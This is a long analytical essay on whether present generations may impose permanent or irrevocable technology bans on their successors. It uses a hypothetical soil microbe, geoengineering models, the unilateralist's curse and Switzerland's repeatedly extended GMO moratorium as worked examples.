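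Agmon argues in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* that Jefferson's scheme of holding a new vote every 19 years fails by its own standard, which is that people should live only under laws they have consented to. The scheme lacks the consent of everyone who reaches voting age after the vote and everyone who never agreed to accept the majority's decision. With a voting age of 18, a person who turned 18 the day after a vote on the microbe would be almost 37 at the next one.

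Tremmel replies to the complaint about young people that ordinary elections also exclude some of them, though for four or five years instead of nineteen, and that it is better for one group to miss a vote than for many generations never to have one. The complaint about people who reject majority rule is harder to answer, and would require something close to unanimous approval of every law. Madison thought unanimous approval impossible. Agmon finds that the available repairs make the scheme either impractical or redundant.

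Individual consent is a poor standard for judging a ban, because hardly any law could satisfy it. Tremmel's definition of sovereignty is more useful. He calls a generation sovereign if it has "a realistic chance" to live under constitutional provisions of its own choosing, and only some bans leave later generations that chance.

### Degrees of permanence

Some bans are harder for later generations to change than others. A country's parliament could ban the microbe by ordinary statute, which a later majority can repeal, or by a statute that requires a larger majority for repeal. The ban could instead go into the constitution, where changing it would take either the usual amendment procedure or a harder one specific to that clause. The constitution might also forbid any amendment of the clause.

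Such clauses are fairly common. Tremmel cites a study by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who examined 735 past and present constitutions and found irrevocable clauses in 28 per cent of them, though none was wholly unamendable. The clauses most often protect the system of government, which in some countries is a monarchy. Iran's constitution makes the Islamic character of the state unalterable. This record is a reason for suspicion, since people who declare a rule eternal have often been protecting their own position.

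Many irrevocable clauses protect another part of the constitution but not themselves, so a later parliament could delete the clause and then change whatever it protected. *Legislative Entrenchment* suggests writing the repeal rule so that it covers itself. Posner and Vermeule admit that legislators could still get around it. In their bicycle ban example, a later legislature might redefine "bicycle" or fine police officers who ticket cyclists. A parliament that wanted the microbe could reclassify it as a fertiliser or stop paying the inspectors. Posner and Vermeule reply that lawyers have to recognise evasion of every kind of law.

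A temporary ban that nobody can end early can bind people more tightly than a permanent ban that parliament can repeal at any time. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran, 2018) describes a classification by the legal scholar Julian Eule that includes laws that block change for a set period or until a set event occurs. A thirty-year moratorium with no possibility of early repeal would fall into this class. It would exceed Jefferson's nineteen-year limit, and some people would spend their whole working lives under it without a chance to change it.

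### May a legislature bind its successors?

American courts have long held that one legislature may not bind the next. For example, when Ohio's legislature "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, the Supreme Court held that a later legislature could move the seat.

Posner and Vermeule want to abandon this rule. They argue that a government that cannot easily break its promises can borrow more cheaply, and that a legislature may want to put a divisive question aside while it does other work. They also point to sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. Later legislators cannot end an entrenched law by ordinary repeal, but they also cannot keep a law with a sunset clause by doing nothing, and hardly anyone thinks sunset clauses are illegitimate.

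Posner and Vermeule accept that entrenchment has a drawback, because a later majority cannot use what it has learned in the meantime. They think this drawback and the benefits of commitment both vary from case to case, so neither supports a general rule. For a technology ban, that means weighing cases where lifting the ban would be right against cases where it would be wrong. They also observe that later legislators will always have other matters to deliberate about, which is true but little comfort to legislators who care most about the entrenched one.

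Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, defended the traditional rule in reply. According to Doran, most American scholars who have written on the subject agree with them that entrenchment is unwise and unconstitutional. Both sides recognise that every law affects the future and that repeal is often difficult. Critics of entrenchment hold that these effects differ in kind from a rule that forbids a later majority to act.

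Doran thinks the dispute matters little in Congress. Each chamber decides its own procedures, so if a later Congress ignored an entrenched statute and passed a contrary one, its own decision would make the new law valid. The old statute would bind current legislators only if they chose to respect it. Lesser obstacles matter more in practice, such as committees that control the agenda and minorities that can prolong debate. But a legislature cannot remove a constitutional clause by changing its own procedures, and a state cannot amend a treaty alone, so the dispute still matters for bans written into constitutions or treaties.

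### Whether release binds more tightly than a ban

An example that Posner and Vermeule wrote for another purpose applies well to technology. A legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park could ban them and require a two-thirds majority for repeal, or it could replace the smooth concrete paths with gravel. Either way, a later majority that wants to cycle may be unable to, because it lacks the votes or is unwilling to pay for new concrete. Posner and Vermeule ask why the legislature may lay the gravel but not entrench the ban.

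Later generations could repeal a ban, but they could not remove the microbe once it had spread through every field. Anyone who objects to a ban because it binds later people therefore seems to have a stronger objection to release. Jefferson's principle supports this conclusion too. If the microbe ruins the soil, the people who released it have destroyed something they were only entitled to use. Even if it proves harmless, later farmers cannot choose to farm without it.

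Michael Klarman, a critic of entrenchment, draws a distinction that could defend release against this argument. He contrasts a majority that unavoidably affects the future by governing the present with one that seeks direct control over the future without needing it to govern the present. A government that releases the microbe to improve next year's harvest is the first kind, while one that adds a clause against repeal to its ban is the second, because the ban would protect its own citizens just as well without the clause.

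The distinction identifies a real objection to an irrevocable ban, since the people who enact it deliberately take authority over people who are not yet there to object. But it does not show that releasing the technology leaves those later people freer. A farmer with ruined soil has lost more choices than one who is forbidden to use a new microbe, whatever the earlier government intended. Levinson and Sachs call the case for policing formal entrenchment but not other kinds "uneasy".

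Legal restraints also need living people to apply them. If governments ban the microbe in 2030, the ban will restrain a farmer in 2080 only if the inspectors and courts of 2080 enforce it. So the complaint that the dead bind the living is partly a complaint about a living minority that uses an old rule to block the majority. By contrast, the microbe, once released, would keep spreading even if everyone alive wanted it gone.

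### Replies on behalf of release and of bans

Supporters can answer that releasing the microbe gives later generations new options as well as taking some away. If the microbe is harmless, farmers could grow food without buying much fertiliser, and might cultivate land that was too poor before. They would lose only the option to refuse the microbe, and perhaps few of them would want that option.

How much releasing a technology binds later generations also depends on whether it has effects only when someone uses it. Nobody can uninvent the landmine, but people who inherit it can still decide whether to use it, as governments did when they joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Published AI models are a harder case, because a government can outlaw running them but one determined user can ignore the law. The argument that nobody can repeal a technology's existence is strongest for technologies that spread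 by themselves or let a single user harm everyone, and much weaker for those that a state must buy, store and deploy.

The comparison also assumed that successors could repeal the ban. But a global treaty might require unanimous consent for any change and give members no right to withdraw. Even if every citizen of one country wanted to leave, the country could do so only by breaking international law, and other countries might respond with sanctions or force. Stronger enforcement would bring such a treaty closer to binding successors as tightly as releasing the technology does.

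Tremmel criticizes the argument that no law is truly irrevocable because people can always revolt. He calls it the most cynical of the arguments for rigid constitutions, since revolutions usually bring unrest and kill many people. He gives the example of Iran, where the authorities brutally suppressed the protests that began in 2009. Anyone who defied an irrevocable ban on the microbe would also be making the choice for everyone else, because the microbe spreads.

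The best argument for a strict ban is that people must survive to choose anything. If a technology could kill most of humanity or destroy the institutions through which people govern themselves, banning it removes one choice but protects all the others. Madison made the same argument about repelling an invasion, where far less was at stake. The argument may well apply to an organism that could destroy the world's farmland, but it doesn't apply to most technologies proposed for a ban.

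However, the argument from survival supports a ban without showing that nobody should be able to lift it. A repealable ban protects people just as well for as long as they keep it. Supporters of an irrevocable ban still have to show that b is too high, and the danger of the technology does not by itself establish that.

### What each version of the objection rules out

Some versions of the dead-hand objection rule out every permanent ban, while others rule out only bans that nobody can lift. The table shows how each version applies to a permanent ban that a simple majority can repeal, to an irrevocable ban, and to release.

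| Version of the objection | Repealable permanent ban | Irrevocable ban | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laws expire after 19 years (Jefferson) | Wrong after 19 years | Wrong after 19 years | Wrong if it uses up what later people would hold |
| Everyone affected must consent (the standard that Agmon tests) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| No generation may make a rule unalterable (Paine) | Acceptable | Wrong | Not covered, since release makes no rule |
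| People need a realistic chance to change their rules (Tremmel) | Acceptable, unless something blocks repeal in practice | Wrong | Not covered |
| People need the power to decide, whatever might remove it | Acceptable, with the same exception | Wrong | Wrong, if it removes the decision |
| People should not forgo welfare | Depends on g and b | Wrong if the technology is worth having | Wrong if the technology is harmful |

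A critic who wants to condemn every permanent ban has to argue either that all laws expire or that they bind only people who consent to them. Both arguments would also apply to a permanent law against murder, but few people think that such a law loses its authority after 19 years or fails to bind a person who never agreed to it.

The versions that concern unalterable rules are easier to defend, but as they stand they don't cover release. A critic could use them to reject an irrevocable ban while approving the release of the microbe. That position is consistent, but it is hard to see why the permanence of a law should matter so much more than permanent damage to soil.

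The broader version, about the power to decide, avoids this difficulty. It rules out an irrevocable ban and the release of a self-spreading microbe for the same reason, but it permits a ban that successors have a realistic chance to lift. It also explains why a nine-tenths rule is more troubling than a simple majority, and it doesn't imply that every old statute is unjust.

The objection gives less guidance when both options would take the decision away from later generations. Suppose a laboratory will release the microbe next month unless governments sign a treaty that nobody can amend. By the earlier figures, the treaty is better if the chance that the microbe is harmless is 0.6, and release is better if it is 0.9. Concern for sovereignty would shift the balance somewhat towards the treaty, because ruined soil would limit far more of later generations' other decisions than going without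 the microbe would.

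## Whether later decision-makers can be trusted to lift a ban

Later generations may have the right to decide about a ban and still decide badly, even when they know from research what the nitrogen microbe does to soil. Suppose that by 2060 scientists know for certain whether the microbe is harmless or ruinous. If it is harmless, there is a 95 per cent chance that the governments of the day lift the ban, and otherwise they never get round to it. If it is ruinous, there is still a 30 per cent chance that they lift it, because the bigger harvests will come before the next election and the soil damage after it.

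These governments have a g of 0.95 and a b of 0.3. At a 0.6 chance that the microbe is harmless, a ban they can lift is worth 57 − 36, or 21, by the earlier formula of 60g − 120b. If political pressure raised b to 0.5, the ban would be worth 57 − 60, or −3. An irrevocable ban is worth 0, so the liftable ban is better only while b is below 0.475. Although the science is perfect in both cases, governments with a b of 0.5 do slightly worse than ignorant ones that never lift the ban.

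If ruined soil meant a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, the limit on b would fall from 0.475 to 0.0475. If the chance that the microbe is harmless were 0.9, there would be no limit, because the liftable ban would be better even if b were 1.

Later decision-makers' timidity is never a reason to prefer an irrevocable ban, because if b is zero, the liftable ban is worth 60g, which is at least 0.

### Why successors may lift a ban wrongly

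*The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks* (Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz, 2013) lists reasons from the debate about solar geoengineering to distrust later decision-makers. In a climate emergency, officials may use the technology as a quick fix. A government that has spent heavily on it may use it to justify the expense. Researchers and companies that depend on it may lobby for its use. People may also mind its side effects less once it exists.

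The American Meteorological Society warned in 2009 that geoengineering "may enable short-sighted and unwise deployment decisions". Members of the public seem to share the worry. In an international survey that Goeschl and colleagues cite, respondents agreed very strongly that research would produce a technology that governments would use regardless of public opinion. The survey measured people's expectations, so it isn't evidence of how governments behave.

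Competition can lead even a careful expert to make a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the case of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939, he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Although he understood the physics very well, he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

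People may also forget the danger, because a successful ban prevents the disaster that would remind them. Farmers in 2080 will know the price of fertiliser but will never have seen the microbe ruin a field.

A faction can capture the decision without bribery. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is a bad idea often never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could do it favours the enthusiasts. A review of the microbe ban in 2060 could have the same problem, because the scientists who know the microbe best will mostly be those who chose to spend their careers on it. A faction can also push the other way. Fertiliser companies would have good reason to keep a harmless microbe banned, and their influence would lower g.

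A decision to lift a ban is harder to call an error when it comes from a change in values. Suppose people in 2060 care less about wild plants and more about cheap food, and so accept risks their grandparents would have refused. They might have lost sight of something important or corrected an old prejudice. Anyone who calls their decision an error is assuming that today's values are the right ones.

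### Why they may do better

Later decision-makers will know things that the people who impose a ban can only guess, such as how much food they need, what fertiliser costs, and whether chemists have found a substitute. They may also have seen how other countries handled similar organisms. Some of them will have to farm the soil afterwards, which gives them a reason to be careful that the legislators of 2030 lack.

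Later decision-makers may also be wiser. This hope is important in longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is one of the most important moral priorities. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to reflect on what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. On this view, survival is valuable partly because it leaves the hardest choices to people who will understand them better.

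Critics reply that survival passes those choices to whoever holds power later, which might be a dictator or a society that no longer thinks about such questions. They add that the argument is weakest when people most need it, because cruel or careless people would have the same choices and use them badly. If later people are wise and kind, the future will probably go well anyway.

The longtermist argument supports banning a technology that could destroy humanity, such as a lethal microbe, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban that nobody can lift. Someone who expects later decision-makers to be wiser should want to leave the decision to them. They might still fear a repeal clause, though, because a foolish government in 2050 could lift the ban and release the microbe long before a wise one takes office in 2300.

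### Ulysses and his crew

People who want to take a decision away from their successors often appeal to the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain precommitment, which means acting now to prevent oneself from making a bad decision later, as a smoker does when he throws away his cigarettes.

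Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, sets out Elster's five conditions for such an act. It must make a chosen later decision more likely. It must remove some option, and it must work through something outside the person's mind. It must be easier than resisting the temptation later. And it must be something the person does rather than merely fails to do.

A ban on the microbe seems to meet these conditions. Courts and inspectors exist outside anyone's mind, and a parliament would find it easier to pass the ban in 2030, when nobody earns a living from the microbe, than to resist a large industry in 2060. Some lawyers defend constitutions similarly. Law & Liberty's *There's No Such Thing as a Constitutional Free Lunch* quotes the American judge David Brewer, who thought a constitution should protect "Peter sober from Peter drunk". The article argues that a constitution would not prevent rash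 decisions if a majority could change it as easily as an ordinary law.

A permanent ban passed in 2030 would bind different legislators in 2060, whereas Peter sober binds only himself when he restrains Peter drunk. Elster came to think he had overlooked this difference. In *My Most Regretted Statements*, Elster (2017) lists among his errors his 1979 suggestion that voters use regular elections to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness, and says that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind".

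In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind by telling him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that even Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears. A ban on the microbe would likewise bind farmers who wanted it all along, as well as people not yet born.

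According to Rothwell, Elster's deeper reason is that a person has one part that makes long-term plans and other parts that give in to impulse, whereas a society has "neither an ego nor an id". Its groups disagree, and none has a natural claim to be the part that plans.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is the best-known critic of the comparison with Ulysses, which he discusses in *Precommitment and disagreement* (1998). Kis (2009) explains Waldron's main objection in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. Ulysses knows that he will be out of his mind when he hears the song, so he has good reason to trust his earlier judgement. But when a later majority disagrees with an earlier one, both may be sane and sincere, and then there is no reason to call the earlier opinion the society's real one. The philosopher David Estlund adds that, for Waldron, people not only disagree about politics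 but can do so reasonably.

Waldron concedes that societies sometimes panic, but argues that panics are short, so a rule that delays the decision would be enough. That is a good reply to the fear of a single bad year, but a much weaker one if the pressure to lift a ban would last for decades.

He also worries about who has the power to release someone from a precommitment. Suppose a man at a party gives his car keys to a friend and asks for them back only when he is sober. If his baby falls ill at midnight and nobody else can drive, the friend, rather than the man himself, has to decide what to do. Rothwell replies that the man gives away the keys in order to lose control, and that a precommitment can turn out badly and still be a precommitment. Both points seem right. But an irrevocable ban is more like throwing the keys into a river, because nobody could lift it even if a famine in 2060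 made a risky microbe worth releasing.

Kis defends precommitment without assuming that successors will be irrational. Even sane, public-spirited people need a procedure for settling their disagreements, and if one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions, they have a reason to bind themselves to it. A defender of an irrevocable ban could similarly argue that never lifting the ban is more reliable than letting successors choose. Under the formula, this claim holds if b is more than half of g. But Kis is defending ways of making decisions, and an irrevocable ban rules out one decision whatever the evidence for it. His argument therefore gives more support to a careful procedure for lifting a ban than to having no procedure.

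### A successor who makes light of the side effects

Goeschl and colleagues model a generation that could develop solar geoengineering for its successors but does not trust them with it. The current generation chooses whether to pay for research and how far to cut carbon emissions. The later generation then learns whether the climate is very sensitive to carbon or only mildly so, and chooses how much geoengineering to use. It can't use any if the current generation has not done the research.

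The later generation chooses the amount of geoengineering, D, that minimises

λ²(R − A − D)² + (1 − β)ρD

Here R is the rise in atmospheric carbon if nobody cuts emissions, A is the amount cut, and λ is the sensitivity of the climate. The first term is the damage from the remaining warming. The second is the damage from side effects such as changed rainfall, equal to ρ per unit of geoengineering. The bias, β, is the share of the side-effect damage that the later generation ignores, so at β = 0 it agrees with the current generation. If the later generation uses any geoengineering, it prefers the amount R − A − (1 − β)ρ/(2λ²), which increases with the bias.

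The current generation anticipates this but counts the side effects in full. In one set of values that Goeschl and colleagues mention, the climate has a one in ten chance of being very sensitive, damage is four times as high if it is, and ρ is 1.15. The table shows what their equations imply for these values. The last column compares the total expected cost of emission cuts, warming and side effects, excluding research, with the cost if nobody ever develops the technology.

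| Share of side effects that successors ignore | Best emission cut now, as a share of R | Effect of developing the technology on total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 7% lower |
| A quarter | 56.9% | 6% lower |
| Half | 57.5% | 4% higher |
| All | 57.5% | 45% higher |

If the current generation can trust its successors, it should pay up to 7 per cent of the total cost for the research. This maximum price falls as successors ignore more of the side effects, and it reaches zero when they ignore about 41 per cent. Beyond that point, the current generation should refuse the research even if it is free.

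The current generation can also respond to a biased successor by cutting emissions further. Its best cut without the technology is 56.5 per cent, and it can cut less if it develops the technology for successors it trusts. If it develops the technology for successors who ignore a quarter of the side effects, it should cut slightly more than 56.5 per cent, because they will use less geoengineering if they inherit less carbon. Similarly, a government that distrusts its successors with the nitrogen microbe could invest in cheaper fertiliser, which might lower b without binding anybody.

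The model supports a research ban only for someone who accepts measuring bias from the current generation's point of view. Goeschl and colleagues say this bias may come from a real change of preferences as well as from lobbying or panic. The later generation could reply that the current one exaggerated the side effects. The model also assumes that refusing to do the research keeps the technology out of successors' hands. If successors could develop it within a few years, refusing would achieve much less.

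### When the people in between care less

In *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?*, Quaas, Quaas and colleagues (2017) ask whether a generation could have reason to refuse research even if its successors had the same preferences. They model three generations (grandparents, parents and children). The grandparents decide whether to investigate solar geoengineering. The parents decide how much to spend on cutting emissions. The children find out how bad the warming is and decide whether to use geoengineering. The research is open-ended, so it may show that geoengineering works or that it would make matters worse.

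They find that the grandparents should do the research unless two conditions both hold, and that it may be worth doing even then. The first condition is that the grandparents discount the future hyperbolically, applying a higher discount rate to the near future than between two distant dates. The second concerns how well emission cuts reduce the risk of severe warming.

An example based on the simplest case in the paper shows how hyperbolic discounting could make knowledge harmful. Suppose the parents can prevent severe warming by spending 60. If they spend nothing, severe warming is certain and harms the children by 200. Geoengineering has an even chance of working, and if it does, it reduces the harm to 80. If it doesn't work, the children won't use it.

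In an illustration by Quaas and colleagues, the parents discount at 2 per cent a year, so over a 30-year generation they count a unit of harm to the children as 0.55 units of harm in their own time. The grandparents discount heavily at first but at only 0.1 per cent a year between the parents' time and the children's, so they count the same unit as 0.97 units of harm in the parents' time.

| What the parents know | Harm to the children if the parents spend nothing, as the parents count it | What the parents do | Resulting cost, as the grandparents count it |
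|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 × 140 = 77 | Spend 60 | 60 |
| Geoengineering works | 0.55 × 80 = 44 | Spend nothing | 0.97 × 80 = 77.6 |
| Geoengineering would do harm | 0.55 × 200 = 110 | Spend 60 | 60 |

Without research, the parents are frightened enough to cut emissions, and the cost is 60. With research, the cost averages 68.8, because the parents leave the problem to their children if the news is good. The grandparents therefore prefer to keep the parents ignorant. If the grandparents weighted the children's harm at 0.55, as the parents do, the average cost with research would be 52, and they would want the research. They would also want it at their own weight of 0.97 if working geoengineering reduced the harm to 50, because the average cost would then be about 54.

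The other condition is that prudence is lower than risk aversion. Let p(A) be the chance of severe warming after the parents spend A on emission cuts. Prudence is −p‴/p″ and risk aversion is −p″/p′. Here both depend mainly on the climate and the technology for cutting emissions. If prudence is high enough, the parents respond to bad news about geoengineering by cutting emissions so much more that the expected damage falls overall. The grandparents then want the research even if they discount hyperbolically.

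It isn't obvious that a society should discount hyperbolically, since that makes its plans inconsistent over time. But a government could end up doing it unintentionally. If citizens each discount at a constant rate but their rates differ, a government that averages their preferences will discount hyperbolically.

Quaas and colleagues find that research can start a "slippery slope" by making deployment more likely, and that it may reduce spending on emission cuts. Both are familiar objections to research, but neither effect is by itself a reason to refuse it, since people who learn that a technology is safe ought to use it more and spend less on alternatives. A campaigner who wants to ban research on these grounds also has to show that the next generation would neglect the generation after that.

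Both models concern bans on research rather than bans on use. If a ban on releasing the microbe still allowed laboratory work, it would not keep the parents ignorant, so it could not serve the grandparents' purpose.

### Many chances to make one mistake

Successors who can lift a ban usually have more than one chance to do so. Suppose the microbe is ruinous and the signatories review the ban every two years, with only a 2 per cent chance of lifting it at each review. The chance that the ban survives the first 35 reviews is 0.98³⁵, or about 0.49. So there is about a 51 per cent chance that the signatories release the microbe within 70 years, even though each review is 98 per cent reliable. In the formula, b is therefore about 0.51, not the 0.02 for a single review. With a g of 0.95, the ban is worth about −4.

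A review that wrongly keeps the ban can be corrected two years later, but one that wrongly lifts it cannot, because release is irreversible. The cumulative chance of wrongly lifting the ban therefore grows with each review.

More reviews also raise g. For g to reach 0.95 over 35 reviews, each review needs about an 8.2 per cent chance of lifting the ban if the microbe is harmless. The next table uses these two rates and leaves out the cost of delay.

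| Number of reviews | g | b | Value of the ban at a 0.6 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 9.3 |
| 35 | 0.95 | 0.51 | −3.8 |

The value is highest after about a dozen reviews and then declines. If the microbe were harmless, reviewers would probably have released it in one of the early reviews, so each refusal is evidence of danger that later reviewers should take into account. After twelve refusals, the chance that the microbe is harmless has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.41. Reviewers are still more likely to release a harmless microbe than a ruinous one at the next review, but the loss from ruined soil is three times the gain from a harmless microbe, so the expected loss from that review (about 3.6) slightly exceeds the expected gain (about 3.3).

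The same arithmetic applies when many people decide at once, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If N people can each carry out a harmful project, and each has a chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If 35 countries could each release the microbe, and each had a 2 per cent chance of error, the result would again be 51 per cent.

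Each person in the model wants only what is best for everyone, and their estimates of the project's value are too high as often as they are too low. But the person with the highest estimate decides for the whole group. In one example, the typical error is as large as the harm the project would do, and the chance that somebody goes ahead reaches about 50 per cent with only four people.

Their clearest real case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859, a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting and said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

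The curse works in reverse when every signatory must agree to lift the ban. If the microbe is harmless and each of 35 signatories has a 98 per cent chance of recognising this, the chance that all of them vote to lift the ban is only 49 per cent. Requiring unanimity therefore multiplies the errors that keep g low, while letting any member leave multiplies those in b.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, take a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. They admit that history does not clearly support them, because people who defied their contemporaries often brought progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds a general defence of acting alone on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential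 for other reasons. A good average record is also a weak reason to act alone when one mistake could ruin soil everywhere.

All these figures assume that errors are independent, which they seldom are. Reviewers in different years may rely on the same flawed study or faulty test. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that reviewers would never release a ruinous microbe, and a 10 per cent chance that a persistent mistake gives every review a 20 per cent chance of releasing it. The average chance of error per review is still 2 per cent, but the chance of wrongly lifting the ban over 35 reviews falls from 51 per cent to about 10 per cent.

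Correlation helps less than this suggests, because it can also lower g. If reviewers share an exaggerated fear of the microbe, holding more reviews won't correct it. If every review reached the same decision, 35 reviews would be no better than one, and the ban would be worth 2.5. Shared errors also make voting less effective as a remedy. If each of 35 signatories has an independent 2 per cent chance of making a mistake, a majority is extremely unlikely to make it, but if they all rely on the same study, the vote is only as reliable as that study.

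### Whether the people imposing the ban are any better

Anything that could lead successors astray could also affect the people who write the ban. They too face elections and lobbyists, and they may also be panicking. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc writes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2026) that he likes to ask his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. With a technology ban, there may be no neutral party to decide whether to trust the people who wrote it or their successors.

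Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who cited the Book of Daniel to show that even Persian kings could not repeal a law once they had established it. In that story, officials who were jealous of Daniel persuaded King Darius to forbid prayer to anyone but himself for thirty days. Daniel prayed anyway. Darius spent the rest of the day looking for a way to save him but could not change the law, so Daniel was thrown to the lions, though an angel protected him. A faction had captured the people making the law, and because nobody could repeal it, the king could not correct the mistake when he saw it.

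The unilateralist's curse can affect bans too. If any one of 35 parliaments could impose an irrevocable ban, and each had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly banning a harmless technology, the chance that at least one would do so would be 51 per cent. Repeated chances for error therefore make wrongful irrevocable bans more likely, as well as wrongful liftings.

Doubt about today's judgement favours successors, however, only if today's estimates tend to be too pessimistic. If the real chance that the microbe is harmless is as likely to be 0.3 as 0.9, the average is still 0.6, and the value of each ban is unchanged. But legislators probably pass bans when people are unusually alarmed, so the estimate behind a ban may be too low. If the right figure were 0.8, a ban that successors could lift would be worth 76 − 60b when g is 0.95, or 46 even if b is 0.5.

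A defender of an irrevocable ban has to identify a fault that later legislators will have and today's legislators do not. Today's legislators should release the microbe only if they think the chance that it is harmless is above 0.75. If later legislators follow the same rule, weigh the evidence as well as today's do, and treat earlier refusals as part of that evidence, then letting them decide can't make the expected outcome worse.

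Temptation is the most plausible reason to distrust later decision-makers. In 2030, no company sells the microbe, no government has spent billions on it, and no rival country is using it. By 2060, all of that may have changed, and the pressures that Goeschl and colleagues describe would affect successors much more than they affect today's legislators. This argument is strongest for a technology that nobody has built yet. It is much weaker when an industry already exists, because the people writing the ban then face the same pressure from that industry, and perhaps also from competitors who want the technology banned permanently.

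## Choosing the terms on which a ban can end

A judge who only partly trusts later decision-makers can choose a ban that is harder to lift than an ordinary one but not permanent. A good rule for ending a ban lowers b much more than it lowers g. A ban on the nitrogen microbe is worth 21 if the governments of 2060 described earlier (g = 0.95, b = 0.3) can lift it with a single decision, and twice as much if they have to decide twice.

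The table sets out the main terms that a drafter can use. Real bans often combine several of them.

| Terms | Who has to act | If nobody acts | Error that becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Supporters, who must pass a new ban from scratch | The ban ends | Letting in a disastrous technology |
| Expiry unless renewed | Supporters, who must win a renewal vote | The ban ends | Letting in a disastrous technology, or keeping out a good one if renewal becomes routine |
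| Scheduled review, with the ban as default | The reviewers, then opponents, who must win a vote | The ban continues | Keeping out a good technology |
| Stated conditions | Researchers, and whoever certifies their results | The ban continues | Keeping out a good technology if the conditions are too strict, or letting in a disastrous one if they are too loose |
| Supermajority repeal | Opponents, who need more than a simple majority | The ban continues | Keeping out a good technology |
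| Repeated confirmation | Opponents, who must win several separate decisions | The ban continues | Keeping out a good technology |

### When nobody decides

Parliaments often fail to reach a decision, so it matters whether the ban continues or expires by default. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the governments of 2060 are deadlocked, whether or not the microbe is harmless. If the ban continues by default, it is worth four fifths of 21, or about 17. If it expires by default, a deadlock leads to release on today's odds, which is worth −60, and the value of the ban falls to about 5. If the chance that the microbe is harmless is 0.9, expiry is the better default, and the ban is worth about 73 with it, compared with 61 if the ban continues by default.

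Inaction should therefore lead to whichever outcome looks better on present evidence. For these stakes, the two defaults are equally good when the microbe has a 0.75 chance of being harmless, and so are release and an irrevocable ban. The choice of default matters less for a technology that governments can withdraw, because they can correct an accidental lapse.

An expiry date still has the advantage of requiring the ban's supporters to renew it, so later generations do not live under it merely because nobody got round to repealing it. Jefferson wanted laws to lapse for this reason.

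But expiry also imposes a choice on later people. Even if they are content with the ban, they must spend time and votes to keep it, so it is odd to say that expiry respects their sovereignty. An expiry date also weakens any policy whose benefits come slowly. A company may not spend twenty years developing a cheaper fertiliser if the banned microbe could become legal in year twelve, and voters are less willing to make long-term sacrifices if they expect a later government to abandon the policy. Finally, a date chosen decades ahead may arrive when few people are thinking about the subject. A campaign that grows because people care about an issue is more likely to produce a serious public debate.

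These objections are strongest against a rule meant to protect later generations, which works only if it lasts, and weaker where renewal takes one short vote. The complaint about badly timed debates also applies to scheduled reviews, but a review that attracts little interest does less damage if it leaves the ban in place instead of letting it lapse.

### Twenty years of Swiss renewals

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on the commercial growing of genetically modified crops, against the advice of the government and parliament. The moratorium exempted research so that scientists could study the risks before it ran out, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes*, a report on one of the later extensions. Parliament has since extended the moratorium five times. It now lasts until the end of 2030, according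 to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the Swiss biosafety committee (SECB).

*Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* (Isliker, Fischer and Hettich, 2026) traces how the reasons for extending the ban changed.

| Extended to | Main reasons given |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | To wait for a national research programme and prepare rules for growing both kinds of crop side by side |
| November 2017 | Public opposition, and the reputation of Swiss farming as free of modified crops |
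| December 2021 | The same |
| December 2025 | Legal questions about new gene-editing methods, and a wish to see what the EU would do |
| December 2030 | To give parliament time to pass rules for those methods |

The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) records that the government said the first extension of the country's moratorium on genetically modified crops would allow time to develop scientific principles. A research programme reported in 2012 that these crops carried no greater risks than conventionally bred ones. Parliament still extended the moratorium the next year.

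The Swiss Federal Council proposed rules for growing both kinds of crop, but parliament firmly rejected them in 2017. Parliament also removed the Council's legal duty to write the detailed rules that farmers would need once the moratorium ended. In its report on the next extension, the Council then listed the missing rules among the problems still to solve.

Isliker and colleagues argue that the moratorium is no longer a proportionate way to protect health or the environment, and that it has weakened research even though field trials are legal. Preparing a trial application takes about six months, and the authorities take about six more to decide. A scientist who succeeds still has no prospect of seeing the crop on Swiss farms.

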